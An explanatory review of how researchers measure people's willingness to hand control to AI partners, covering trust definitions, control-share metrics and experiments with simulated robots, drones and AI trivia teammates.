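# Measuring willingness to delegate control to an AI partner in human-AI teaming experiments

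## What it means to hand control to an AI partner

Human-AI teaming experiments put a person and an AI partner on a shared task and record how the two divide the work. The AI partner may be a software agent, a robot or another automated system. Among other things, researchers try to measure the person's willingness to delegate, that is, to let the AI partner carry out or decide a part of the task that the person could have kept. Some researchers record what people do during the task. Others ask people how much they trust the partner, or what they would hand over to it in the future.

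Interest in this question predates current AI. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Human-factors researchers use "misuse" for relying on automation that is failing, as the crew did, and "disuse" for rejecting automation that could help, as the mill operators did. Designers who want to prevent either need to know how readily people hand over control and why.

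A single trial shows why willingness to hand over control is hard to measure. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid map to a goal. They could switch at any time between manual control, where they steered the robot square by square, and automatic control, where it drove itself, by pressing a button for each. Unexplored parts of the map were dark and could hide craters, and driving into a crater ended the trial in failure. Participants started each trial with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for failing, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each step they drove by hand. After a group of four trials, they filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the robot.

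A participant might steer a robot through the first half of a map, switch to automatic control, reach the goal and later give the robot a middling rating. Researchers have used both the switch, which is a behavior, and the rating, which is a self-report, as measures of trust, but the two may disagree.

### Trust and the acts that go with it

The rating concerns trust, which Lee and See define as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Pressing the button is a behaviour that may or may not follow from this attitude. Lee and See connect the two using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the robot trial, the participant might believe that the robot has steered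 well so far, come to trust it, intend to let it drive the next stretch, and press the button.

Some operators trust the automation and intend to use it but don't, because they have no time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload also affects what people do, as does self-confidence, their belief in their own ability to do the task without the AI.

Definitions of trust place it at different points in that sequence. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), writing about organisations, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely used. A participant who thinks well of the robot but intends to keep steering would count as trusting under Lee and See's definition, but hardly at all under Mayer's. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How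 to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that experimenters do not commonly build a definition of trust into their designs. Their *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”* list nine uses of Lee and See's definition and five of Mayer's. They warn that some of the experiments may have captured something other than trust.

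In behavioural terms, pressing the automatic button is delegation, because the robot then acts without the participant approving each step. Adoption is different, because the person sees the AI partner's suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used a trivia tournament that included both. On some questions, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the team on its own unless the human players had muted it beforehand. On others, the humans gave their own answer, then saw the AI teammates' suggestions and chose a final answer. A muted AI's suggestions still appeared on the second kind of question, so a team that distrusted its judgement about when to buzz but valued its knowledge could refuse to delegate to it and still adopt its answers.

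Compliance means doing what the AI or the system prompts, such as switching a robot to automatic control because a message recommends it. Reliance broadly means acting on or through an AI, but authors often narrow the term without clearly saying so. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, uses it to mean leaving automation alone while it raises no alarm. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures in AI-assisted decision-making, uses it to mean accepting or rejecting advice case by case. A high reliance score can therefore reflect many actions in one experiment and none in another.

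### Inferring willingness from what people do and say

Kohn and colleagues describe trust as a latent variable, one that researchers have to infer from its effects. Willingness to delegate is also latent. Researchers can infer it from a choice, such as pressing the automatic button, from the reward a person gives up to keep control of a decision, or from an answer to a question.

Asking people whether they would delegate to an AI is easy, but answering commits them to little. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed participants an AI's answers to questions about short videos. They then asked whether, on a similar task in future, participants would reject the AI's help, use it and check the output, or delegate fully. Nothing in the experiment depended on the reply, so Chiatti and colleagues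 call this intended delegation. They distinguish it from enacted delegation, in which participants hand over control during the task and this affects the result.

A choice with consequences is harder to dismiss, but it can have several causes. Kohn and colleagues call this an example of the "inverse problem", trying to infer the cause of a behaviour from the behaviour itself. A person who distrusts a system may still leave it running because they are too busy to take over or were not properly trained.

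How much a choice to delegate reveals depends on the situation. The person must be able to do the task themselves. Someone who can't read Finnish and gives a Finnish letter to a translation program has not weighed the program's translation against their own. Delegating must also carry some risk. Kohn and colleagues argue that when there is no uncertainty about the automation and nothing to lose, certainty and control take the place of trust. Earlier experimenters created risk by tying bonuses to the running of a simulated pasteurisation plant, or by threatening a simulated convoy with attack. Vereschak and colleagues also advise giving participants something at stake.

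Finally, the person must be free either to keep control or to hand it over. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which people remotely guided a robot along a path, with more or less help from the robot's control system. The experimenters, not the operators, set the level of help. Operators reported more trust when the robot had more control, but since they didn't choose that level, it isn't evidence of how much control they would have handed over.

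Conlon and colleagues' robot trial meets all of these conditions. The participant can steer and loses points for hitting a crater, and both buttons stay on the screen.

### Delegation among the behavioural measures

Kohn and colleagues classified how researchers have measured trust in automation and found nine behavioural measures. The table shows what researchers record for each one and how they usually interpret it.

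| Measure | What the researcher records | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The person gives the automation a task they could have done | Strong sign of trust |
| Compliance or agreement rate | Share of recommendations or alarms that the person follows | More means more trust |
| Reliance | The person leaves the automation alone while it raises no alarm | More means more trust |
| Intervention | The person takes control back | Sign of distrust |
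| Verification | The person checks the automation's work | Sign of distrust |
| Decision time | Time the person takes to decide about the automation, often whether to follow its advice | Faster means more trust |
| Response time | Time to react to an event in the automation's part of the task | Slower means more trust, on mixed evidence |
| Stake in an economic trust game | Money the person sends to a partner, which may come back multiplied | More means more trust |
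| Combined team performance | Joint score when the automation makes no errors | Higher means more trust |

The two timing measures relate to trust in opposite ways. A person who trusts an adviser accepts its recommendation quickly, but a person who trusts a machine to watch for trouble reacts slowly when trouble comes. A researcher who uses reaction times to measure trust therefore has to know which situation produced them.

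According to Kohn and colleagues, delegation is more active than the other trust behaviours in this list. Reliance can be completely passive. A person who has judged the automation sound and a person who has stopped paying attention both leave the controls alone, so experimenters cannot tell them apart from that behaviour. Delegating takes a deliberate step and exposes the person to whatever the automation does next. This makes it a stronger signal of trust, but it takes extra work to measure because experimenters have to design the task so that a handover is possible.

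The experimenter's choice of starting mode also matters. A participant has to act to delegate if the robot starts under manual control, but can end up with the same division of work by doing nothing if it starts under automatic control.

The argument also contains an assumption that is easier to question. Kohn and colleagues write that delegation requires users to trust the automation more than their own ability to do the task. This idea goes back to experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, which suggested that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence. It works well when doing the task by hand and handing it over are equally burdensome, but in the robot trial they are not.

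On a route of 20 steps, a participant who drives the whole way by hand loses 2 of the 5 points, so one who is certain of avoiding every crater ends with 3. If the robot drives the whole way, a success leaves all 5 points and a crash leaves none, so the expected score is 5 times the robot's chance of success. Handing over therefore gives a higher expected score whenever that chance is above 60 per cent, even for a participant who is sure of doing better by hand. Conlon and colleagues set the points this way to encourage people to use the automation where they thought it appropriate and to finish quickly. But this scoring also means a participant can sensibly delegate to a robot they trust less than themselves.

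Outside the laboratory, the stakes are more often time or effort. Chiatti and colleagues point out that a person may delegate to a less trusted system when tiredness, a deadline or a lack of expertise makes working alone harder. Delegation is still better evidence than a lack of intervention. It shows that the person preferred, on the whole, to hand over control, but trust is only one possible reason for that preference. Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports alongside any behavioural measure to help researchers separate trust from workload and other factors.

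### How rarely experiments offer it, and how loosely authors use the word

Researchers studying AI-assisted decisions have seldom given people the option of delegation, despite its advantages. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 articles and divided their experiments into 131 interaction sequences, each an ordered series of steps between a person and an AI. In 67 sequences, the person saw the AI's answer together with the problem. In 28, the person made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The person could delegate in nine sequences, or about 7 per cent.

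Even those nine differ. In some, people delegated "blindly", without seeing what the AI would decide or supervising it later. For example, investors could either pick stocks themselves or give part of their money to an AI to invest. In others, the AI determined which cases went to the human.

Gomez and colleagues searched for studies from 2013 to June 2023 and left out robotics and gaming, so their figure could not include an experiment like the one with the grid map. It describes research on decision aids, most of it from before AI agents that carry out whole tasks were in common use. It still explains why so much of what researchers know about "reliance on AI" is actually about adoption.

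Delegation is also easy to confuse with adoption because some authors call both delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes delegation as accepting the AI's output instead of acting independently, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts a line of code that an assistant has proposed. That is adoption, since the programmer can read the line first. The experiment still measured delegation, because participants chose in each trial whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and saw the AI's answer only after choosing.

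Others use the wide sense on principle. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who treat delegation as one of several strategies for settling how to make a decision. On this view, deciding whether to act on an AI's recommendation counts as delegating because it concerns whose judgement to use. That works as a theory of decisions, but as a label for measurements it hides an important difference. A person who has seen the AI's suggestion can judge that suggestion, while a person who has not must judge the AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) makes much the same distinction and adds that an agent given a whole task may also plan and act on the user's behalf, which an adviser does not do. The quickest way to tell which kind of choice an experiment measures is to check what participants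 could see when they chose.

### Validity, reliability and two kinds of association

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects what it is meant to measure rather than something else. If participants in the robot trial switch to automatic control mainly to save a tenth of a point per step, a count of the robot's moves has poor construct validity as a measure of trust, even if the software counts them accurately.

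A reliable measure gives similar readings when nothing relevant has changed, and the items of a reliable questionnaire rise and fall together. (In this field, "reliable" can also describe an AI that is usually right.) The trust questionnaire in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* had a Cronbach's alpha of .968. Alpha is a common index of how closely the items of a scale move together, and its maximum is 1, so this is very high. The questionnaire scores also correlated at .873 with a single question about trust. Researchers call such agreement between two measures of the same thing convergent validity, which is one piece of evidence for construct validity.

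This evidence is not decisive, because both measures were self-reports by the same people about the same robot, and anything that biases one is likely to bias the other. The operators in that experiment reported less trust when they struggled to follow the path accurately. They may have had good reason to, or they may have been rating how well the task went. Checking whether a questionnaire agrees with behaviour would be a harder test, because the two share fewer sources of error.

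Any such test can ask about people or about moments. A between-person association tells whether people who trust more also delegate more: participants with high average ratings may hand over most of the route, and those with low averages very little of it. A within-person association tells whether the same person delegates more at moments when they trust more than usual. Chiatti and colleagues separated the two with a subtraction:

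within-person trust on a trial = the trust rating on that trial − the same person's average rating

On the scale from 0 to 4, a participant who averages 3 and gives a 4 and a participant who averages 1 and gives a 2 both score +1. Their averages, 3 and 1, go into the analysis separately as the between-person part.

Trust can perfectly predict which participants delegate without predicting when each of them does. Suppose one participant always trusts the AI partner and always delegates, another never does either, and small changes in their trust ratings have no effect on their choices. A designer who hopes that a better on-screen explanation will lead a hesitant user to delegate more needs evidence that the same person delegates more when their trust rises, which even a strong correlation across users cannot provide.

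## Counting the share of actions or time given to the AI

When software logs every move in a shared task, a researcher can measure delegation by dividing the AI partner's actions by all the actions in the trial. The result is the control share, s:

s = AI actions / (AI actions + participant actions)

If a robot takes 30 steps towards a goal and the participant steers it for another 10, s is 30/40, or 0.75. Some researchers prefer the "control proportion", C, which is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

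C = (robot actions − participant actions) / (robot actions + participant actions)

For the same trial, C is 20/40, or 0.5. It runs from −1, when the participant does everything, to +1, when the robot does. C equals 2s − 1, so its correlation with trust ratings is the same as that of s. A value of 0.5 could be misread, because it means an even split on the s scale but three quarters for the robot on the C scale.

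Researchers also have to choose how to combine trials. Suppose the robot takes all 10 steps on a short map and 10 of the 40 steps on a long one. The average of the two shares is 0.625, but pooling the steps gives 20/50, or 0.40. Averaging weights the maps equally, while pooling gives the long map four times the weight because it has four times as many steps.

### From manual distance to control proportion

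Conlon and colleagues introduced control proportion in the robot trial with the dark map and craters. They based it partly on a measure of control allocation from a 2006 paper by de Visser, Parasuraman and colleagues on assessing human-robot teams. Three of that paper's five authors worked on a closely related experiment a year later.

*Mixed Initiative Team Performance Assessment System (MITPAS) For Training and Operation* (Freedy, De Visser and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 young adults each controlled an unmanned ground vehicle in a simulated reconnaissance platoon. The vehicle could target and fire at enemies by itself, with low, medium or high competence, and the operator could take over with a joystick and pedals. Freedy and colleagues recorded how far each operator drove the vehicle by hand. They called this an objective measure of trust, reasoning that people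 who take over doubt that the vehicle will manage alone.

The vehicle operators started with seemed to affect how much they delegated later. Those who began with the low-competence vehicle later drove the better ones by hand more than those who began with the high-competence vehicle (p < .05). But this evidence is weak because the 12 operators were spread over six orders, with about two in each.

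Driving by hand also had a tactical use, because the vehicle shot more accurately from close up and an operator could compensate for poor aim by driving it nearer to the enemy. Rated trust in the low-competence vehicle rose from 58 to 78 over five trials, and Freedy and colleagues think operators were learning to compensate in this way. If so, more driving by hand went with more trust. The experimenters had also told participants to take over only when they thought it would shorten the mission, so the decision to take over was partly a judgement about time.

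Another drawback of a raw distance is that it grows with the length of the route. Control proportion removes this effect by dividing by the total distance.

### What happened to the share when a robot stated its confidence

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The map was about 30 squares long and 8 high, and contained craters and debris. If the robot drove over debris under automatic control, the debris knocked it into a neighbouring square.

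In some groups of trials, a sentence above the map reported the robot's confidence that it would reach the goal, in five grades from "very bad" to "very good". For participants in the informed condition, the software simulated the robot's drive 100 times and graded the results, while for the others it picked a grade at random. Every participant also did a group of trials with no confidence report. The software separately assigned each person a robot that drove well or one that made about half its moves at random.

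The robot had a larger share of the actions when it stated more confidence. Its share, the control proportion, was lower after reports of "bad" and "very bad" than after "fair" or better (p < .0001). This analysis pooled informed and random reports, and Conlon and colleagues observed that participants tended to follow a report whether or not it was accurate. The pattern was similar for informed reports alone, with less robot control after the two bad grades than after the two good ones (p < .0001). The F statistics for both analyses look misprinted, so only the direction and the p-values are usable.

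People followed the robot's random reports, which makes it harder to treat control proportion as a measure of trust in the robot's driving. A participant who takes the wheel after a random "very bad" is responding to the report, which shows either some trust in the robot's self-assessment or simply compliance with an on-screen cue.

Conlon and colleagues measured trust directly with the reliability and capability scales of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, a published questionnaire, after each group of four trials. Ratings were much higher for the robot that drove well. Compared with no report, informed reports raised capability ratings only slightly (p = .06) and reliability ratings hardly at all (p = .25), both on one-tailed tests. Those p-values are probably too small, because the analysis seems to have counted each rating several times. The tests had about 599 degrees of freedom,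 but 155 people gave only about 310 ratings over two groups of trials.

The results for control proportion and trust compare different conditions, so they don't show that the reports changed what people did without changing what they thought. Conlon and colleagues compared control proportion between grades of report, but compared trust between informed reports and no report. A participant might trust the robot more after each "very good" report and less after each "very bad" one. Their control proportion would then rise and fall from trial to trial, while their single trust rating after four trials could be the same as it would have been without any reports. A fair comparison would need a trust rating after every trial, or the control proportion for the trials without reports.

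The result for trust may not be settled either. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a second paper on an online navigation study, reported that telling operators about the robot's proficiency did increase their trust.

### What else moves the share

A robot that drives badly can have a larger share of the actions than one that drives well, even when the participant hands over the same part of the route. For example, a participant might steer the first 10 squares of a 20-square route and leave the rest to the robot. If the robot goes straight to the goal, it takes 10 actions and s is 0.50. If it wanders and needs 20 actions, s is 20/30, or 0.67.

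This amount of wandering is realistic. In open ground, a robot that makes half its moves at random gets closer to the goal by at most half a square per move on average, so it needs 20 moves or more to get 10 squares closer. Comparing action shares between Conlon and colleagues' two kinds of robot could therefore make people appear to delegate more to the worse one. Counting the squares of the route covered in each mode would avoid this problem.

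Trials that end early are also a problem for this measure. If the robot drives into a crater on its third move, the recorded share is 1, even if the participant meant to take over on the fourth. If a participant reads "very bad" and aborts before anyone has moved, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Conlon and colleagues found more aborted trials when the robot reported its confidence. Some of the people least willing to continue with the robot may therefore contribute little or nothing to the average.

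The share delegated also depends on the price of manual control. Because participants paid for each step they drove by hand, longer routes gave them more reason to delegate. For someone sure of driving safely, delegating is worthwhile if the robot's chance of success is above 80 per cent on a 10-square route, 60 per cent on 20 squares and 40 per cent on 30. The same person could therefore reasonably have a share of 0 on a short map and 1 on a long one without changing their opinion of the robot.

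Even where control costs nothing, the starting point can affect the share. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick. A dial set how much the robot's own command counted, from 0 to 1:

executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × participant's command

The dial started every trial at α = 0.5. In 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5. In 66.7 per cent, the setting did not change during the trial, although participants could also turn the dial before they began to move the arm. About a fifth of trials averaged close to 1, and about a twentieth were at 0.

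Some participants may have wanted an even split, while others may have left the dial alone because they were busy with the joystick. Collier and colleagues started the dial at 0.5 to avoid nudging people towards either extreme, but acknowledge that they may have nudged them towards the middle instead. Starting some people at 0.2 and others at 0.8 would show how much the starting position affects the measured preference.

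A setting of 1 in this experiment was also less than full delegation, because the robot chose the direction but the participant's joystick still governed the speed, and the arm stopped when the participant let go. When the participant and the robot aimed the same way, the arm moved in that direction at any setting. The dial therefore recorded how much say people gave the robot when the two disagreed about direction, which may be closer to willingness to delegate than a count of actions is.

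Small differences in a dial setting like this probably mean little. In a separate test with the dial switched off, most participants noticed a 0.2 difference in α between two attempts, but most judged the levels equal when the difference was 0.1.

### Actions, seconds or decisions

The control share can also be a share of time, as in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021). Twenty people searched a simulated disaster area for a victim, using a robot that they could steer by joypad or send to a point on the map. Ten of them decided alone when to switch between these modes, and the robot drove itself for 79.9 per cent of the time on average. The other ten worked with software that could also switch modes, and their average was 76.8 per cent.

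Time can be compared across robots that move in different ways, but it also includes periods when the person was busy with another task. Chiou and colleagues, for example, had participants spend 30 seconds of each trial judging whether pairs of rotated objects matched, and told them to prioritize this task over driving. Someone who let the robot drive during those seconds was following instructions as well as showing trust.

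A third option is to count decisions. This usually comes closest to measuring willingness, because each decision is the participant's choice. Biswas and colleagues, for example, calculated the share as the fraction of trials that a participant left to the AI.

These counts can give very different results for the same trial. For example, the route in the robot trial could be split into five stretches, and at the start of each, the participant chooses who will drive it. The participant drives the first two stretches slowly, taking 12 actions and 60 seconds to cover 12 squares. The robot drives the next two but wanders, taking 24 actions and 24 seconds to cover another 12 squares. The participant drives the last 4 squares in 4 actions and 16 seconds.

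| What the researcher counts | Robot | Participant | Control share (s) | Control proportion (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 24 | 16 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Seconds | 24 | 76 | 0.24 | −0.52 |
| Squares covered | 12 | 16 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Decisions about who drives | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The robot performed most of the actions, but the participant had the larger share by every other count. A paper that reports "60 per cent delegation" and one that reports "24 per cent" could therefore both be correct about the same person on the same map. A researcher interested in workload might use the share of seconds. The share of decisions is a better guide to willingness, although it gives an easy stretch the same weight as a dangerous one.

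Decisions are also hard to count when people have more than two options. In the 392 trials run by Chiatti and colleagues, participants chose to check the AI's output 230 times, reject its help 114 times and delegate fully 48 times. The share delegated is 12.2 per cent if only full delegation counts, 70.9 per cent if checking counts too, and 41.6 per cent if each choice to check counts as half. Participants were stating what they intended to delegate, but the same difficulty arises when people actually hand over work and then inspect it. Reporting all three frequencies is safer than choosing a weight for checking.

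Some shares do not reflect a person's choice to delegate. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) uses a "subtask allocation ratio", the human's share of the subtasks in a job. Drilling, for example, has five subtasks, including moving the tool roughly into place, aligning it and drilling. A ratio of 0.6 means that the human controls three subtasks and the robot controls two, so the robot's share is 0.4.

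The experimenters fixed the ratio for each condition to compare them, so it describes the system, not what its operators would have preferred. The ratio also counts all subtasks equally. An operator might be willing to let a robot carry the drill to the wall but insist on controlling the drill when it touches the surface. Even if operators chose freely, a ratio of 0.4 could mean they gave the robot two routine subtasks or the two riskiest.

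### When and how often control moved

Participants with the same control share can delegate in different ways. For example, three participants could each let a robot drive for half of a 20-action route, giving them all a control share of 0.50. One lets the robot drive the first 10 squares and then drives the rest. Another switches after every square. The last takes the controls only on squares next to debris, which make up half the route. The first may have lost confidence in the robot, the second can't decide who should drive, and the third seems to know what the robot is bad at.

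Conlon and colleagues logged the position of every action, so a researcher could use their data to tell these people apart, but control proportion discards that information. They also warn that control proportion assumes the robot's proficiency stays fixed. If a robot starts badly and improves, a participant who takes control early and hands it over later may be judging it well throughout, but their share will look like indifference.

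The simplest measure to add to the share is the number of switches between control modes. Chiou and colleagues measured the two separately. Among the ten people whose robot could also switch modes, those who felt that they and the robot understood each other better made fewer switches themselves (ρ = −.66, p < .04). The share of time under automatic control did not correlate significantly with trust, self-confidence or shared understanding.

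This weakly suggests that switches carry information that the time share does not capture. With only ten people and several measures tested, one correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. Ratings of trust in the robot averaged 4.71 out of 5, which left little variation that could correlate with the time share.

In the same group, the software compared the robot's motion with the motion expected from an expert planner, and could change the mode itself when progress fell short. Some of the 76.8 per cent was therefore time that the operator had not handed over. An operator who lets such a switch stand is relying on the robot, perhaps willingly, but has not taken the deliberate step of delegating. Researchers who want to measure delegation in these systems need to log whether the operator or the software started each switch, as well as when it happened.

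Nor does a share reveal whether the person was right to hand over. Freedy and colleagues tried to build this in by weighing takeovers against the expected loss from leaving the vehicle alone, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. Their score adds up the expected losses over a set of trials and divides by the number of takeovers:

relative expected loss = sum of (probability of failure × cost of failure) / number of takeovers

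A high score suggests over-trust, because the operator seldom stepped in although much was at risk. A low score can mean under-trust, or just that the vehicle was safe. To distinguish the two, the researchers also plotted takeovers against expected loss, which would show whether an operator often intervened when little was at risk. They tried this with a single participant and ran no statistical tests. The score is also undefined for an operator who never takes over, though that may be the clearest case of over-trust.

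### Redoing the AI partner's work by hand

People can also leave the AI partner in control but redo its work themselves. A log of who was in control won't show this, because the AI stays in control throughout. Some researchers therefore count duplicated work as an inverse measure of trust.

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, did so with teams of one person and four simulated drones. The drones flew over a desert town, photographed soldiers and, depending on the condition, helped to classify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Participants flew one five-minute mission in each of four conditions:

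- **Manual:** the drones took the photographs, and the participant classified them.
- **Advice:** the drones also suggested a classification, but the participant had to select one.
- **Consent:** the drones selected a classification, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drones classified the targets without waiting, and the participant could correct them afterwards.

In every condition, participants could take their own photographs if they thought a drone had missed something. Rebensky and colleagues treated the number they took as a sign of distrust. Participants took the most in the advice condition and the second most in the consent condition.

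The statistical evidence is weak. The conditions did not differ significantly in an overall test of trust ratings and photographs together (p = .06), or in trust ratings alone (p = .26). The paper reports a significant difference in photographs alone (p = .039), but the F value printed beside it, 2.68, corresponds to a p-value of about .05, so one of the two numbers is probably a misprint.

Rebensky and colleagues had also removed six people as outliers because of their trust ratings and the number of photographs they took, which left 41. If photographs measure distrust, a person who takes an unusual number of them is the kind of person the measure should detect. Removing people based on the outcome being tested can also change the result in ways the p-value does not reflect.

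It is also unclear whether the photographs reflect distrust. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants in the manual condition were too busy to take many, and that the advice and consent conditions gave them more time. The workload scores don't fit this explanation well. Participants rated the advice condition almost as demanding as the manual one (60.8 against 61.2), yet took the most photographs in it. The veto condition had the lowest workload, at 52.6, so participants should have taken the most photographs there if spare time were the main cause. Rebensky and colleagues propose that people became complacent in that condition, which is possible, but the results then need two separate explanations.

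Taking a photograph could also be good teamwork. The drones missed two targets in each mission, and the experimenters had told participants that the drones were about 90 per cent reliable. A participant who photographs a soldier that a drone missed is correcting a real error, and may trust the drones as much as their reliability warrants. Participants found more of the missed targets in the advice and consent conditions, where they also took the most photographs.

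Researchers could make this measure more informative by counting photographs of targets the drones had missed separately from photographs of targets the drones had already recorded. Suppose the drones photograph 24 of 26 targets, and a participant photographs the two missed targets and four already on the list. The drones took 24 of the 30 photographs, so their control share is 0.80. But only four of the participant's photographs duplicate the drones' work, and the participant may have taken those without having looked at the list.

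## Recording single handover decisions and judging their timing

A control share combines many decisions and does not preserve their order. To find out when people hand over control and what happened just before, researchers need a record of each decision. They list every opportunity to hand over or take back control, note what the person chose, and model how the probability of handing over depends on circumstances such as the AI partner's latest error.

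Biswas and colleagues recorded 7,200 choices between answering alone and delegating to an AI. Their 240 participants each did ten trials of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures. The AI was right on 30 per cent of the grammar trials, 60 per cent of the travel trials and 90 per cent of the picture trials. After each trial, participants saw both the correct answer and the AI's. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

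Suppose someone has eight such choices and makes them in this order: AI, AI, AI, AI, self, self, AI, self. The AI makes an error on the second trial. Three measures follow from the record:

delegation rate = choices to delegate / opportunities to delegate = 5/8

switch rate = changes of controller / opportunities to change = 3/7

delay after an AI error = further delegations before the person takes control back = 2

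The switch rate is the number of switches divided by seven, because the first choice has no earlier choice to differ from. The delay is undefined for people who never take control back. Excluding them makes the average delay look too short, because they are the slowest to react.

Biswas and colleagues modelled the choices with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of delegating. They used ratings from the previous trial so that the ratings came before the choice they were meant to explain. With both ratings in the model and scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 1.92 for belief in the AI's accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence. A participant with an even chance of delegating would therefore have a chance of about 55 per cent if they rated the AI 0.1 higher, and about 46 per cent if they rated themselves 0.1 higher. The model had no separate baseline for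 each participant, so these figures mix differences between people with changes in the same person.

A participant who is slow to take over after the AI makes an error can look careless but be acting reasonably. Suppose they think the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it succeed on 8 trials out of 10, and expect to get 70 per cent right alone. By Bayes' rule, one error lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy to 8/11, or 73 per cent, so they should delegate again. A second error lowers it to 8/12, or 67 per cent, so they should take over.

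Participants in this experiment changed their beliefs by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. At that rate, a person who would take over after two errors in a row under Bayes' rule would instead take over after four. Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. A rating ten points higher at the end of one task went with a rating about three points higher at the start of another. The delay between an error and a takeover therefore depends on how firmly people held their earlier belief and how fast they learn, as well as on what they think of the AI now.

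### A tournament with a mute button

The trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues recorded both delegation and adoption by the same teams. The first part was held in person on 14 June 2025 and the second online a week later, according to the organisers' results page, QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. The 23 players formed nine teams and had between one and more than seven years of competitive experience. Their AI teammates came from a pool of 16 agents, which entrants in an open competition had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from about 30 to 80 per cent. Players knew the agents only by nicknames and had to learn their strengths by watching them play.

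A game had 20 "tossup" questions, each a series of clues that went from hard to easy. Any player on either team, human or AI, could interrupt by buzzing and answering. A correct answer earned 10 points and a three-part bonus question worth up to 30 more. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost 5 points and shut the whole team out of that question and its bonus, so an AI teammate that buzzed recklessly hurt its team's score. One team muted its AI immediately after it buzzed on a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence, when the correct answer was Christ.

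Teams could mute an AI at the start of a game or between questions, and the mute lasted for the rest of the game. Muting did not affect bonus questions, which measured adoption. On these, the humans gave a first answer and then saw both AI teammates' suggestions, each with a confidence score and an explanation.

Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. Each of the 387 is a recorded response to a tossup, with a note of whether the AI was muted. Their data summary lists about 150 muting decisions, which seems too many to be separate presses of the mute button. The study had 24 games, with two teams in each and two AI agents per team, so teams could have muted agents at most 96 times if each mute lasted to the end of a game. The 150 probably include questions that a team played under a mute it had chosen earlier. If so, teams made far fewer than 387 deliberate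 choices about delegation.

The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of muting. Teams also muted the agents up to 30 per cent more on topics that were hard for the agents, such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to leave them active on literature and military history. The teams had some reason to be wary, since 29.4 per cent of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0 per cent of human ones.

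Teams took turns picking AI agents, with the lowest-scoring team first, and could mute an agent only after picking it. At the in-person event, teams mostly preferred the agents that scored more points (a rank correlation of .76). Online, the correlation was .57, which was not statistically significant with only eight agents. These picks are useful evidence because teams had to make them, whereas a team could leave an AI unmuted without thinking about it.

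### The same teams once they could see the answer

On bonus questions, teams had no answer of their own or were unsure of it about half the time, and they adopted an AI answer in 96.3 per cent of those cases. Their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, up from 42.8 per cent before they saw the AI's suggestions. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4 per cent of the time.

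Gor and colleagues report that teams erred more often by ignoring the AI than by following it. Teams with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from an AI in 3.9 per cent of cases, and teams with a right answer gave it up for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. The results page gives an example of the second error, in which teams had discussed Luxembourg City, the correct answer, until the AI agents suggested Bonn and Brussels.

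With muting, teams most often made the opposite error, leaving an AI active for longer than was good for their score. The two results were measured differently, but they give reason not to use one behaviour to predict the other. A team can check an AI's answers closely when it sees them and still be slow to stop the AI from answering without review.

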